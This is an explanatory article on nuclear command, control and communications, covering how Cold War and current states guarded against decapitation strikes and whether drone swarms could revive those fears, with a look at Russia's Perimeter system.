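# Drone Swarms and the Fear of Decapitation Strikes on Nuclear Command and Control

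## How nuclear forces are commanded and what a decapitation strike would attack

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating by killing its leaders or disabling the system through which they command their weapons. The weapons themselves may survive. During the Cold War, the fear was that nuclear missiles would carry out such a strike. Some analysts and governments now fear that drone swarms could do so too. A swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, vessels or satellites that coordinate with one another, and it might reach a leader, a warning radar and a communications relay at about the same moment. Analysts dispute whether swarms could carry out a decapitation strike. Even if they could not, a government that expects to lose the ability to give orders has reasons to launch early, hand launch authority to subordinates or automate retaliation.

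A decapitation strike would target a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, command posts and links the state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do, and order or withhold nuclear use. The American version is the best documented. It has about 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators. The armed services built it piece by piece over decades, without an overall design, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026).

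### From warning to launch

If another state fired ballistic missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars would then track the missiles in mid-flight. The US military wants both kinds of evidence before it reports an attack with confidence, a rule it calls "dual phenomenology." The two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

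The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work of identifying an attack into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect an event; in correlation, staff combine the data with intelligence; in warning, they check its validity in voice conferences with the sensor sites; and in assessment, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, judges whether North America is under attack. Assessment rests partly on human judgment, and better equipment cannot remove the chance of error. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Under the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but cannot reduce it to zero. Commanders facing short-range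 missiles in a regional war accept more false alarms in return for speed. Strategic warning must meet a much stricter standard because a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

An emergency conference then links the president to the defense secretary, the country's highest-ranking military officer and several senior commanders. They describe the attack and the options, but the president alone decides. A military aide carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans, and the president carries the "biscuit", a card with codes that confirm the order comes from the president. According to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, though officers may raise doubts about its legality.

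Once the president has authenticated the order, the military transmits it to the forces as an emergency action message, and crews in missile launch centers, bombers and submarines carry it out. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, adds another function of command and control, which is lasting control over surviving forces. Somebody has to be able to order a second salvo or stop the war, and an attacker who kills the other side's leaders also kills the people who could agree to a ceasefire.

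Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps would leave the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide how to respond.

### Positive and negative control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must meet two competing requirements. Positive control means the weapons fire when the legitimate leader orders it, while negative control means they do not fire otherwise, whether through accident, theft or an officer acting alone. American officials shorten this to "always/never".

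*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) explains why a state cannot maximize both its ability to launch when ordered and its safeguards against unwanted use. Giving lower commanders the ability to fire makes the response faster and harder to prevent, but leaves fewer people between a mistake and a launch. Tight oversight by leaders makes unwanted use less likely, but slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to decapitation. For example, a permissive action link, a lock on the weapon that opens only with a code from higher authority, stops a rogue crew from firing, but it also stops a loyal crew whose superiors died before they could send the code.

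Every state must at some point give soldiers the ability to fire its nuclear weapons, and Arceneaux classifies states by when they do so. Under "delegative" control, commanders have this ability even in peacetime. Under "conditional" control, leaders hand it over early in a crisis, and under "assertive" control, only late in one. He places Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one. Assertive control is the least likely to turn a crisis into an accidental war, but it carries a greater risk that a first strike will prevent any retaliation. A government that starts to worry about decapitation therefore has a motive to loosen its negative control during a crisis, when officers are most likely to misread what they see.

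### Three ways to decapitate

Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, describes a nuclear decapitation attack on the United States as one that would eliminate the president and the designated successors and damage NC3 badly enough to prevent retaliation. Edelman is a former US under secretary of defense for policy, and he has nuclear attack in mind, but the description fits other means as well. It covers three separate routes:

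- **Killing the decision-makers.** The weapons, sensors and links survive, but nobody with the authority to order a launch does.
- **Blinding the warning sensors.** Leaders are alive and connected, but do not know that an attack is coming, or are not sure enough to act.
- **Cutting the links to the forces.** Leaders are alive and informed, but their orders do not arrive.

States have built backups against each of these. If leaders are killed, designated successors take over. If fixed command centers are destroyed, US commanders can move to aircraft. The Department of Defense says one flying command post is always ready to take off within minutes, from a location that changes. A different type of aircraft can relay orders to submarines and bombers, and can itself launch land-based missiles. Satellites and radars overlap, and separate sensors detect nuclear explosions. Orders and warnings travel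 by telephone line, undersea cable, aircraft and satellite. Hayes describes warning data going out in parallel over a fast everyday path that would not survive an attack and a slower one designed to survive.

Because of these backups, an attacker would need to succeed on all three routes almost at once. Blinding the sensors cannot by itself prevent retaliation, because the explosions that follow would give any surviving leader enough evidence of an attack. Killing a president passes authority to a successor, who still has sensors and links. Cutting some of the links leaves a government that knows it is under attack and will use the rest. In principle one route could suffice, if the attacker killed every person with launch authority or cut every link for good. No planner could count on doing either, so a realistic plan has to combine partial successes. These have to come close together because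 the first blow is itself a warning. A government that loses its radars ten minutes before its communications has ten minutes to act on its suspicions.

In a hypothetical case where an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of cutting each of five links, it would cut all five only about 59 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself five times), and would still have done nothing about the leaders or the sensors. But the chances may not be independent, because the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can damage many electronic systems together, and so could any attack that hits everywhere at once. There may also be fewer backups available than a list of them suggests. Edelman points out that a bird strike or a collision on the ground can put a scarce airborne command post out of service.

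Disrupting communications may also delay retaliation without preventing it. The Department of Defense expects nuclear effects to disrupt some of its communications for minutes to hours. To prevent retaliation, the attacker would have to keep the links down or destroy the weapons during the outage.

A state might consider decapitation despite the poor odds because destroying every weapon in a large arsenal looks harder still. Edelman quotes the political scientist John Steinbruner, who wrote in 1981 that decapitation was "probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in nuclear war". Edelman concedes that the possibility may be slight but takes it seriously because of what would follow.

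An attack on NC3 can look like a decapitation strike even if it isn't meant as one. Nuclear and conventional forces share many sensors and links, a condition called entanglement. Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these shared systems, even those far from the fighting.

### Retaliating before, after or without an order

A second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. A state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating is said to ride it out. Much Cold War thinking about stability rested on the idea that if both sides can ride out an attack and still retaliate, neither gains by striking first. Strategists usually focus on whether the missiles survive, but the reasoning fails equally if the missiles survive and the command system does not. This is why the fear of decapitation unsettles even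 states with large, well-protected arsenals.

Launch on warning means launching when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. Leaders act while they are still alive and able to reach their forces, so an attacker gains little by aiming the incoming missiles at them. But this depends on the sensors. If an attacker blinds them in time, leaders get no warning, and if leaders launch in response to a false alarm, they start the war themselves. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders of the option answer that a president is free to wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. That answer is less convincing in a crisis when the radars have just stopped working.

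Under predelegation, leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons if the leaders cannot be reached. Because other people can then lawfully give the order, killing the leaders is less useful to an attacker, but negative control is also weaker. President Eisenhower approved such arrangements for American commanders in the 1950s.

In a fail-deadly system, loss of command leads towards retaliation rather than inaction, so an attacker who cuts off the capital may trigger the response the attack was meant to prevent. The best-known example is Perimeter, the semi-automatic system that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. The danger is that command can also be lost for reasons other than an attack, which could lead to retaliation by mistake.

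The United Kingdom has a simpler way to retaliate without living leaders. It keeps one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol at all times, and only the prime minister can order a launch. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was the defense ministry's senior policy officer for British NC3, describes two layers of protection against decapitation. In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies to decide on a launch if he or she dies. The second layer is the letters of last resort, for use if the deputies also die or communications fail. Each new prime minister writes one to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. According to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, the letters are handwritten and identical, and are kept in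 a safe inside another safe.

A submarine commander who suspects that Britain has suffered such an attack may open the letter only after a long series of checks. Its contents are secret. The *Guardian* reported in 2016 that the options are said to include retaliating, using the commander's own judgment, sailing to Australia, and joining the American command if it still exists. The public may never learn what any prime minister chose. Pashby (2026) reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the Ministry of Defence has no documents on the options and does not keep superseded letters.

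The secrecy is part of the deterrent because an attacker cannot rule out that the letter orders retaliation, whatever the prime minister wrote. The secrecy also means that the arrangement does not fit neatly under either of the terms above. A letter that orders retaliation makes the system fail-deadly, one that leaves the decision to the commander amounts to predelegation, and one that orders restraint is neither.

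Britain gives up a safeguard to keep positive control. Its missiles have no permissive action links, because a crew that may have to act on the letters after the government is gone cannot depend on a government code. Britain relies on procedure instead. Two people handle a firing message at every stage, and two officers on board, neither of them the commander, authenticate it. Because an enemy cannot easily find the submarine, Britain also does not need to fire quickly, and in peacetime its missiles are at several days' notice to fire.

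### Swarms and massed drones

Most technical definitions of a drone swarm require more than a large number of drones, though news reports often call any large group a swarm. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a short guide from the US Congress's audit office, describes swarm technology as coordinating anything from three drones to thousands, often without direct human control. Kallenborn requires that the drones change their behavior on their own in response to messages from one another. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), adds that the group's behavior arises from these exchanges, so a human commander gives the swarm a task instead of steering each drone.

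Massed drones are many drones used at once without coordinating among themselves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that one application can now send commands to many drones together while the drones exchange no information with each other. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical force of 500 drones that follow a script and fly in perfect formation under one operator. This force is not a swarm, because a swarm would adapt to events without a central controller or designated leader. In practice the boundary is blurred, and experts disagree about whether any force has yet fielded a true swarm.

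In an attack on NC3, massed drones can arrive at many places together and exhaust a defense by number alone, but each keeps following its own orders even after the situation has changed. In a swarm, if defenders shot down the drones heading for one antenna, others could in theory detect the gap and take their place, an ability Kallenborn calls self-healing. That would matter to an attacker who has to succeed in several places within minutes and cannot predict which part of the attack will fail.

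## History: how states answered earlier fears of decapitation

From the 1950s to the 1980s, American and Soviet leaders repeatedly worried that a new weapon could kill them or cut their communications before they had given an order. Declassified documents and the accounts of retired officials show that they responded with measures to make the command system harder to destroy and to make it possible to launch nuclear weapons without the president or the Soviet leader.

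### Predelegation before and after Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to North America far faster than a bomber could. The launch alarmed Washington, but American leaders had already begun to loosen their control over nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, dates the first steps to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defense of US territory. In May 1957 he approved wider guidelines that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if, for example, a nuclear attack on the United States had begun and nobody could reach the president.

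Officials took until 1959 and 1960 to turn these guidelines into detailed instructions, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. He worried that a commander might assume authority "through accident or misinformation." At a June 1958 meeting he objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out," though he conceded that speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

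The instructions covered only major attacks, and the authority lapsed once a commander could reach the president or a successor. But the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces abroad. Burr notes that if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the US commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

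Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Until 1968 the government also had standing plans for an automatic "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that gets official records declassified, describes the plans in its 2012 posting *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. The response would have hit both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. Johnson changed the policy in October 1968.

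The Air Force took a different approach to its bombers. In a memo to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*), its chief of staff complained of poor early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the bombers on alert. The proposed remedy, called "Fail Safe", was to launch the bombers on warning but have them turn back at a set point unless they received a "go" message. In tests, the message reached 95 percent of the aircraft. If communications had failed, the bombers would have turned back, the opposite of what happens in a fail-deadly system. The scheme protected the bombers from a surprise attack, but an attacker who silenced the command system could still have kept them from retaliating.

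### Command posts under the ground and in the air

American officials also looked for places from which leaders could give orders during an attack. In November 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a command center 3,500 feet below the Pentagon, with tunnels to the White House. He wanted it to withstand several direct hits from weapons of 200 to 300 megatons, far larger than any bomb ever tested. According to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013), the government never built it, partly because the Joint Chiefs thought it too small. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also planned a deep bunker, but its commander, General Thomas Power, stopped the project, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history.

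Aircraft were the more lasting answer, because a ballistic missile cannot easily hit a moving command post. From February 1961 until July 1990, Strategic Air Command always had a command aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air with a general on board. Another aircraft, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, stood ready for the president, and the military also kept emergency command ships.

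Bunkers and aircraft were of little use to a president who could not reach them in time. In the late 1960s, Soviet submarines with nuclear missiles began regular patrols off the American coasts, which further shortened the warning a president might have. Burr (2012) summarizes a Pentagon history that covers the vulnerability of US command from the 1950s on. One report from the period concluded that a president could try to survive an attack by escaping or try to command US forces, but could not do both.

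### Launch on warning

Another way to deal with short warning was to launch sooner. From around 1960, new early-warning radars gave the United States about 15 minutes' notice of an attack by land-based missiles, and infrared satellites added earlier and better evidence in the early 1970s. Launch on warning therefore became more practical just as some officials began to doubt that command posts and missile silos would survive an attack.

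Officials disagreed about whether to rely on launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, the arms control director, Fred Iklé, called it "accident prone" and "dangerous". Secretary of State Henry Kissinger suggested that better control arrangements could prevent any missile launch without presidential authority. He and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning, and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, saw some advantage in appearing irrational to the Soviets.

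In the same year, Builder, Kephart and Laupa of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force, proposed a more cautious version. The United States would build the ability to launch its land-based missiles during an attack, but the decision to launch would depend partly on confirmed reports that Soviet warheads had exploded in the country. This would have greatly reduced the danger from a false alarm, but it would have meant losing some missiles and possibly some leaders. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a prompt-launch option has been part of US strategy since the late 1970s despite frequent criticism from insiders.

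### Estimates of how few weapons it would take

By the early 1980s, several American analysts had concluded that the command system was easier to destroy than the weapons. Steinbruner, in the 1981 article from which Edelman took his remark about decisive victory, judged that fewer than 100 well-aimed nuclear weapons could stop the United States from coordinating its forces. Even 50 would probably be enough to prevent the government from directing those forces "to coherent purposes". He still expected that some bomber crews, submarine officers and missile crews could retaliate on their own and do great damage. His estimate therefore concerned control over a nuclear war, which is easier to destroy than the ability to retaliate.

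In a report for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, also found the communications system frighteningly vulnerable to a Soviet decapitation attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon*. In a 1985 book he argued that this weakness pushed the United States towards launching quickly, because it could not count on being able to give orders later. He recommended a policy of "no immediate second use", under which the country would wait before retaliating and build a command system that could survive the wait.

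Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, emphasized that estimates of vulnerability depend on the scenario. In a surprise peacetime attack, leaders would be in their offices and most command aircraft would be on the ground, whereas in a crisis the system would already be on alert. The estimates also depend on the attacker's goal. A few dozen weapons might be enough to disorganize the American response, but an attacker who wanted to be confident of preventing any response would need many more, and perhaps no number would suffice.

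All three were writing about nuclear warheads, one of which can destroy a hardened command post. These estimates cannot be used to calculate how many conventional drones would do comparable damage.

### The Carter and Reagan programs

President Carter issued several directives in 1979 and 1980 that called for more durable communications and better plans for the survival of the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (1981) describes the change in nuclear doctrine that they were part of. The older doctrine required forces that could retaliate promptly and on a large scale. The new one also required the ability to fight a longer and more controlled nuclear war, which needed a command system that would keep working past the first half hour.

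President Reagan spent billions of dollars on the problem and, according to Burr, kept his top priority secret. His program included jam-resistant satellites, a network of radio towers built to withstand electromagnetic pulse, and better command aircraft. The President and the Bomb's *Reagan- U.S. Command and Control Directive* summarizes a directive that emphasized survivability and endurance, the ability to keep operating during a long war. The directive also ordered extensive background checks on people who worked with nuclear weapons, so Reagan was also strengthening negative control.

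One argument for this spending was that it would reduce crisis instability. The journalist Eric Schlosser, drawing on a Pentagon study from the period, concluded that the United States could hope to win a nuclear war only if it launched first. Sturdier communications reduce the incentive to launch first without giving anyone new authority to launch. However, Soviet planners could read the same improvements as preparation to fight and win a nuclear war, especially as more accurate American missiles came with them.

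### Pershing II and the VRYAN program

Soviet leaders worried most about the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that the United States planned to station in West Germany from late 1983. American officials maintained that it could not reach Moscow from there, but Soviet planners assumed that it might, in less than ten minutes. It was also accurate enough to threaten command bunkers. A Soviet leader could have had less time to respond to a Pershing II than an American president had to respond to a submarine-launched missile.

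The KGB and its military counterpart had been looking for signs of an attack since 1981, under a program called VRYAN, from the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack." Officers in Western capitals had lists of signs to report, such as lights burning late in defense ministries or unusual blood donation drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later described how his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

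The KGB also used a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a secret 1990 report. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet experts thought the country was safe from an American first strike if the score was at least 60, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The model could not correct for biased reports. Officers who search only for signs of an attack will find some in any large government, and they collect little evidence that no attack is coming.

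### Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a few missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was real, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, 2001). The satellites' sensors had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

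On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), the researcher Podvig gives reasons to doubt the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized it as false. If none had, the leadership's most drastic step would have been a preliminary command, which prepares the forces to launch but does not launch them. The Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before retaliating. Podvig still praises Petrov, who had to contradict a computer under great pressure without knowing what his superiors would do.

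Podvig's main evidence for the Soviet policy is handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, a Soviet official who worked on strategic programs for decades. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) reproduces them. According to Khromov, the order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He wrote the notes in the margins of Podvig's book on Russian forces to correct it. The book had treated launch on warning as a main Soviet option, which Podvig now attributes to American terminology. Khromov's account fits what Podvig knows of the command system's design, but it is still largely one well-placed official's word. A preliminary command sent by mistake in that tense autumn would also have been dangerous, even if it could not launch a missile.

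In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders raised the alert level of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. But the historian Simon Miles argues in a 2020 article, based partly on records from former Soviet allies, that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was imminent.

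The first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany only after the exercise had ended. The search for signs of an attack had started more than two years earlier, so the Soviet government was responding as much to a weapon it expected to face as to weapons it already faced.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union began work on Perimeter in the 1970s, before the dispute over Pershing II, and put it into service in January 1985. Strictly speaking, Perimeter is a backup communications system that uses rockets to transmit launch orders. People often use the name, or "Dead Hand", for the whole procedure for retaliating without living leaders. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Podvig's book, and Podvig's later writing describe this procedure in roughly the following steps:

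1. The supreme commander issues the preliminary command, normally after sensors report a missile attack. This connects the communication links so that they can carry a launch order, and it can also give command centers conditional permission to retaliate by themselves.
2. Seismic and other sensors check for nuclear explosions on national territory.
3. The system checks whether the command center can still communicate with the supreme commander. If it can, the decision stays with the supreme commander.
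4. If there have been explosions and contact is gone, authority passes to the crew on duty in a central or reserve command center, who can order a launch with their own codes.
5. The crew launches command missiles, which carry radio equipment in place of warheads. They broadcast the order and the codes to the surviving forces for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

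Besides discouraging decapitation, this arrangement gives a leader a reason to wait. A leader who sees a possible attack on a screen can issue the preliminary command and delay the decision to launch, knowing that retaliation will follow if the attack is real. Podvig argues that this reduces the pressure on leaders, because nobody has to do anything irreversible until there is proof of an attack. A few American writers have proposed a system of their own for similar reasons.

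The benefit depends on the preliminary command remaining a cautious step, but the command center of the Soviet missile forces once issued it by accident. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) retells the story from a book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear command. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the mistake. Their judgment prevented a wider alert, but in a real attack it might have delayed retaliation.

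### How automatic is it?

Accounts disagree most about the fourth step, including those former Soviet officials gave in interviews in the early 1990s. General Varfolomey Korobushin described a system that, once activated in a crisis, would launch all the missiles automatically. General Andrian Danilevich recalled that planners had considered automatic launch but rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a weapons designer, said that the design had been completed but that the military leadership turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

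The documents are evidence that launching required a human decision, at least in the Soviet period. According to Podvig's book, designers considered a version in which the command missiles would launch unless someone stopped the process within a set time. Officials rejected it because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the launch. In a 1985 memo, the Communist Party official Oleg Belyakov complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention. He would probably not have complained if the system already worked that way. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched to automatic mode only when war seemed close, and would have told the adversary.

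Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop and later modernize Perimeter, has written that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, treats the difference as enormous, because an officer in the automated mode can hesitate and recheck the evidence. Leaders would still have to select the automatic mode, but the system would then need no further human decision. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government, but Khalin's words come from a Russian newspaper for missile veterans.

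Podvig answers that the automatic mode is not new, since the capability existed in the 1980s. This claim is weaker than his 2006 statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. The two are compatible if the equipment could work automatically but nobody ever operated it that way. He also doubts that having a person at the last step matters much, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little judgment. He worries more about automation earlier in the process, when people assess warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

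Podvig may underrate the officer's judgment, since most recipients of the mistaken preliminary command in his own example did not act automatically. Still, an officer who has lost contact with the leadership and whose instruments show nuclear explosions has far less reason for doubt than someone who sees a satellite alarm in peacetime.

### The reports about Object 1335

In late September 2026, many news outlets reported that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand. The reports originated in a joint investigation published on 26 September by the Danish outlet Danwatch, the British *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes how its reporters collected more than two million documents from a Russian military procurement database. Thousands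 of orders concerned Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen mountain in the Urals.

The evidence of construction is strong. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometers of electric cable for the site. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and that satellite images show large heaps of excavated rock.

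The link to Perimeter comes mainly from articles by Russian officers. Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on trial duty, and a Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. Both men were in a position to know and made specific statements, but neither explained what each part of the bunker does. BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026), a Russian summary of the British article, reports that the newspaper acknowledged nobody could confirm the exact purpose of parts of the site.

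The word "reactivated" is probably wrong. "Nothing was ever deactivated," Podvig told The Insider. The Dossier Center's own material supports him. It published a photograph of a poster on the history of the military unit that runs the bunker, which shows construction beginning in 1982 and continuing to the present day. Even Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о модернизации советской системы ответного ядерного удара* (2026), a Russian news story that repeats a dubious claim about automatic launch after 20 minutes without orders, acknowledges that there is no evidence Perimeter was ever switched off.

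Some commentators saw the construction as a sign that Russia had new fears of decapitation. Podvig rejects that reading too, because any nuclear-armed state needs a command system that can survive an attack. The timing gives little support for a link to drones, since the heaviest purchases came in 2020 and 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the large drone campaigns that followed. Engineers also designed the bunker to withstand a direct nuclear strike.

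### Whether these precedents apply to drones

States adopted most of these measures to counter nuclear missiles that could arrive within minutes. Drones are much slower. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometers, so a government that detects it early has time to move its leaders and consult. The government therefore has less reason to launch on warning than it would against a Pershing II missile.

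However, warning time depends on detection as well as speed. Eisenhower first predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons when bombers were the main threat. They took hours to arrive but might have slipped past weak radar coverage. Small drones launched from close by could also arrive with almost no warning. The comparison is limited, because the bombers carried nuclear weapons and could have destroyed Washington as well as killing the president.

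The United States faced a cheap conventional threat to some of its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when it kept Jupiter missiles above ground in Italy and Turkey. Members of a congressional committee heard in 1961 that a saboteur could disable them with three rifle bullets. In response, some officials argued for removing the missiles, and the United States withdrew them after the Cuban missile crisis as part of the settlement. But the bullets threatened only a small group of missiles, and the United States could still have retaliated without them.

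The Soviet procedure also leaves a gap in Russia's defenses against conventional decapitation. A conventional swarm could kill Russia's leaders and cut their communications without producing nuclear explosions. If the procedure still works as Podvig and Khromov describe it, the duty crew would then not receive authority to launch. The requirement for nuclear explosions protects against a nuclear war started by mistake, but a government that came to fear a conventional decapitation strike would have a reason to drop it. No public evidence shows that Russia has done so.

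## Theory: why swarms could make leaders fear decapitation

No nuclear crisis has yet turned on a drone swarm, so the case that swarms could lead to nuclear war rests mostly on reasoning about what leaders would do. The argument has four steps:

1. Swarms make conventional attacks on a nuclear command system cheaper and harder to trace.
2. Leaders who expect such attacks doubt that they could still retaliate.
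3. They adopt counter-decapitation measures, such as launch on warning or predelegation, so that they can retaliate anyway.
4. A rival takes these measures for preparations to attack, and considers striking first.

The rival's preparations then confirm the first government's fears, and the steps repeat. Strategists call the result crisis instability, in which each side gains by striking or launching first if it thinks war is near, even if neither side wants a war.

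Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this reasoning directly to swarms. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, and Acton, in his work on entanglement, explain the later steps in more detail, but they write about conventional weapons in general and say little about drones. A chain of individually plausible steps can easily seem more likely than it is. If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance given the earlier ones, all four would happen about 24 percent of the time, though that would still be alarming.

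### Cost and attribution

The evidence that drones are a cheap way to attack comes from conventional war. Joshua Thibert, a former counterintelligence agent, points out in Global Security Review's *The Swarm Matrix* (2026) that defenders may fire a $4 million interceptor at a drone that costs $2,000 to $20,000. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm US forces in a war over Taiwan unless those forces have much larger stocks of counter-drone weapons.

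This price gap matters less for decapitation than for a long war, because a government would gladly spend $4 million to save its leader from a $20,000 drone. Low cost helps the attacker mainly by letting it send more drones than the defenders have interceptors within reach. It also lets poorer states and armed groups afford an attempt.

The political scientist Stephen Cimbala argues in Global Security Review's *Nuclear Deterrence and Drones* that drones are well suited to a preemptive strike on nuclear command centers because they are cheap and hard to detect. He also calls them relatively fast, though few cheap drones are. Most of his argument applies as much to massed drones as to swarms. A true swarm would add coordination, but claims about coordination need some caution. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defense institute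 RUSI, says that people often refer to swarming with "little understanding of what is possible today".

The evidence on attribution is thinner. Johnson notes that loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, can stay in the air much longer than a cruise missile, which could make an attack harder to detect and trace. He also revives the Cold War idea of a "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other, in an article for the Modern War Institute. But his scenarios there involve hacking, fake videos and false reports on social media. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a closer case, in which a third party hacks one side's autonomous weapon during heavy fighting and turns it on the other side's strategic forces. The victim would have very little time to work out who was responsible.

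A drone leaves wreckage, and one with a short range must take off nearby. Investigators can learn a lot from these clues, but they may need days, and leaders may have only minutes to decide how to respond. In a crisis, leaders would probably blame the rival they already expected to attack. Anonymity therefore protects a third party better than it protects that rival. A state that tried to decapitate a nuclear power and hoped to escape blame would be taking a very large risk.

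### Why leaders might doubt that they could retaliate

Johnson describes four ways swarms could threaten a nuclear arsenal. They could search for mobile missile launchers and their command systems, and help missiles get through defenses. They could also jam or destroy air defenses, warning sensors and communications ahead of a larger attack, and hunt submarines. In each case the swarm mainly helps other weapons disarm the victim, so his article is more about losing the weapons than about losing the ability to give orders.

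Johnson calls the resulting pressure "use-them-or-lose-them". A weaker state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons may fire them while it can. Johnson thinks this pressure could arise even if a swarm attacked only air defenses, because that would expose the weaker state's missiles. He thinks it could also arise if a stronger state used swarms to protect its own nuclear sites, because the weaker state's missiles could then do less damage.

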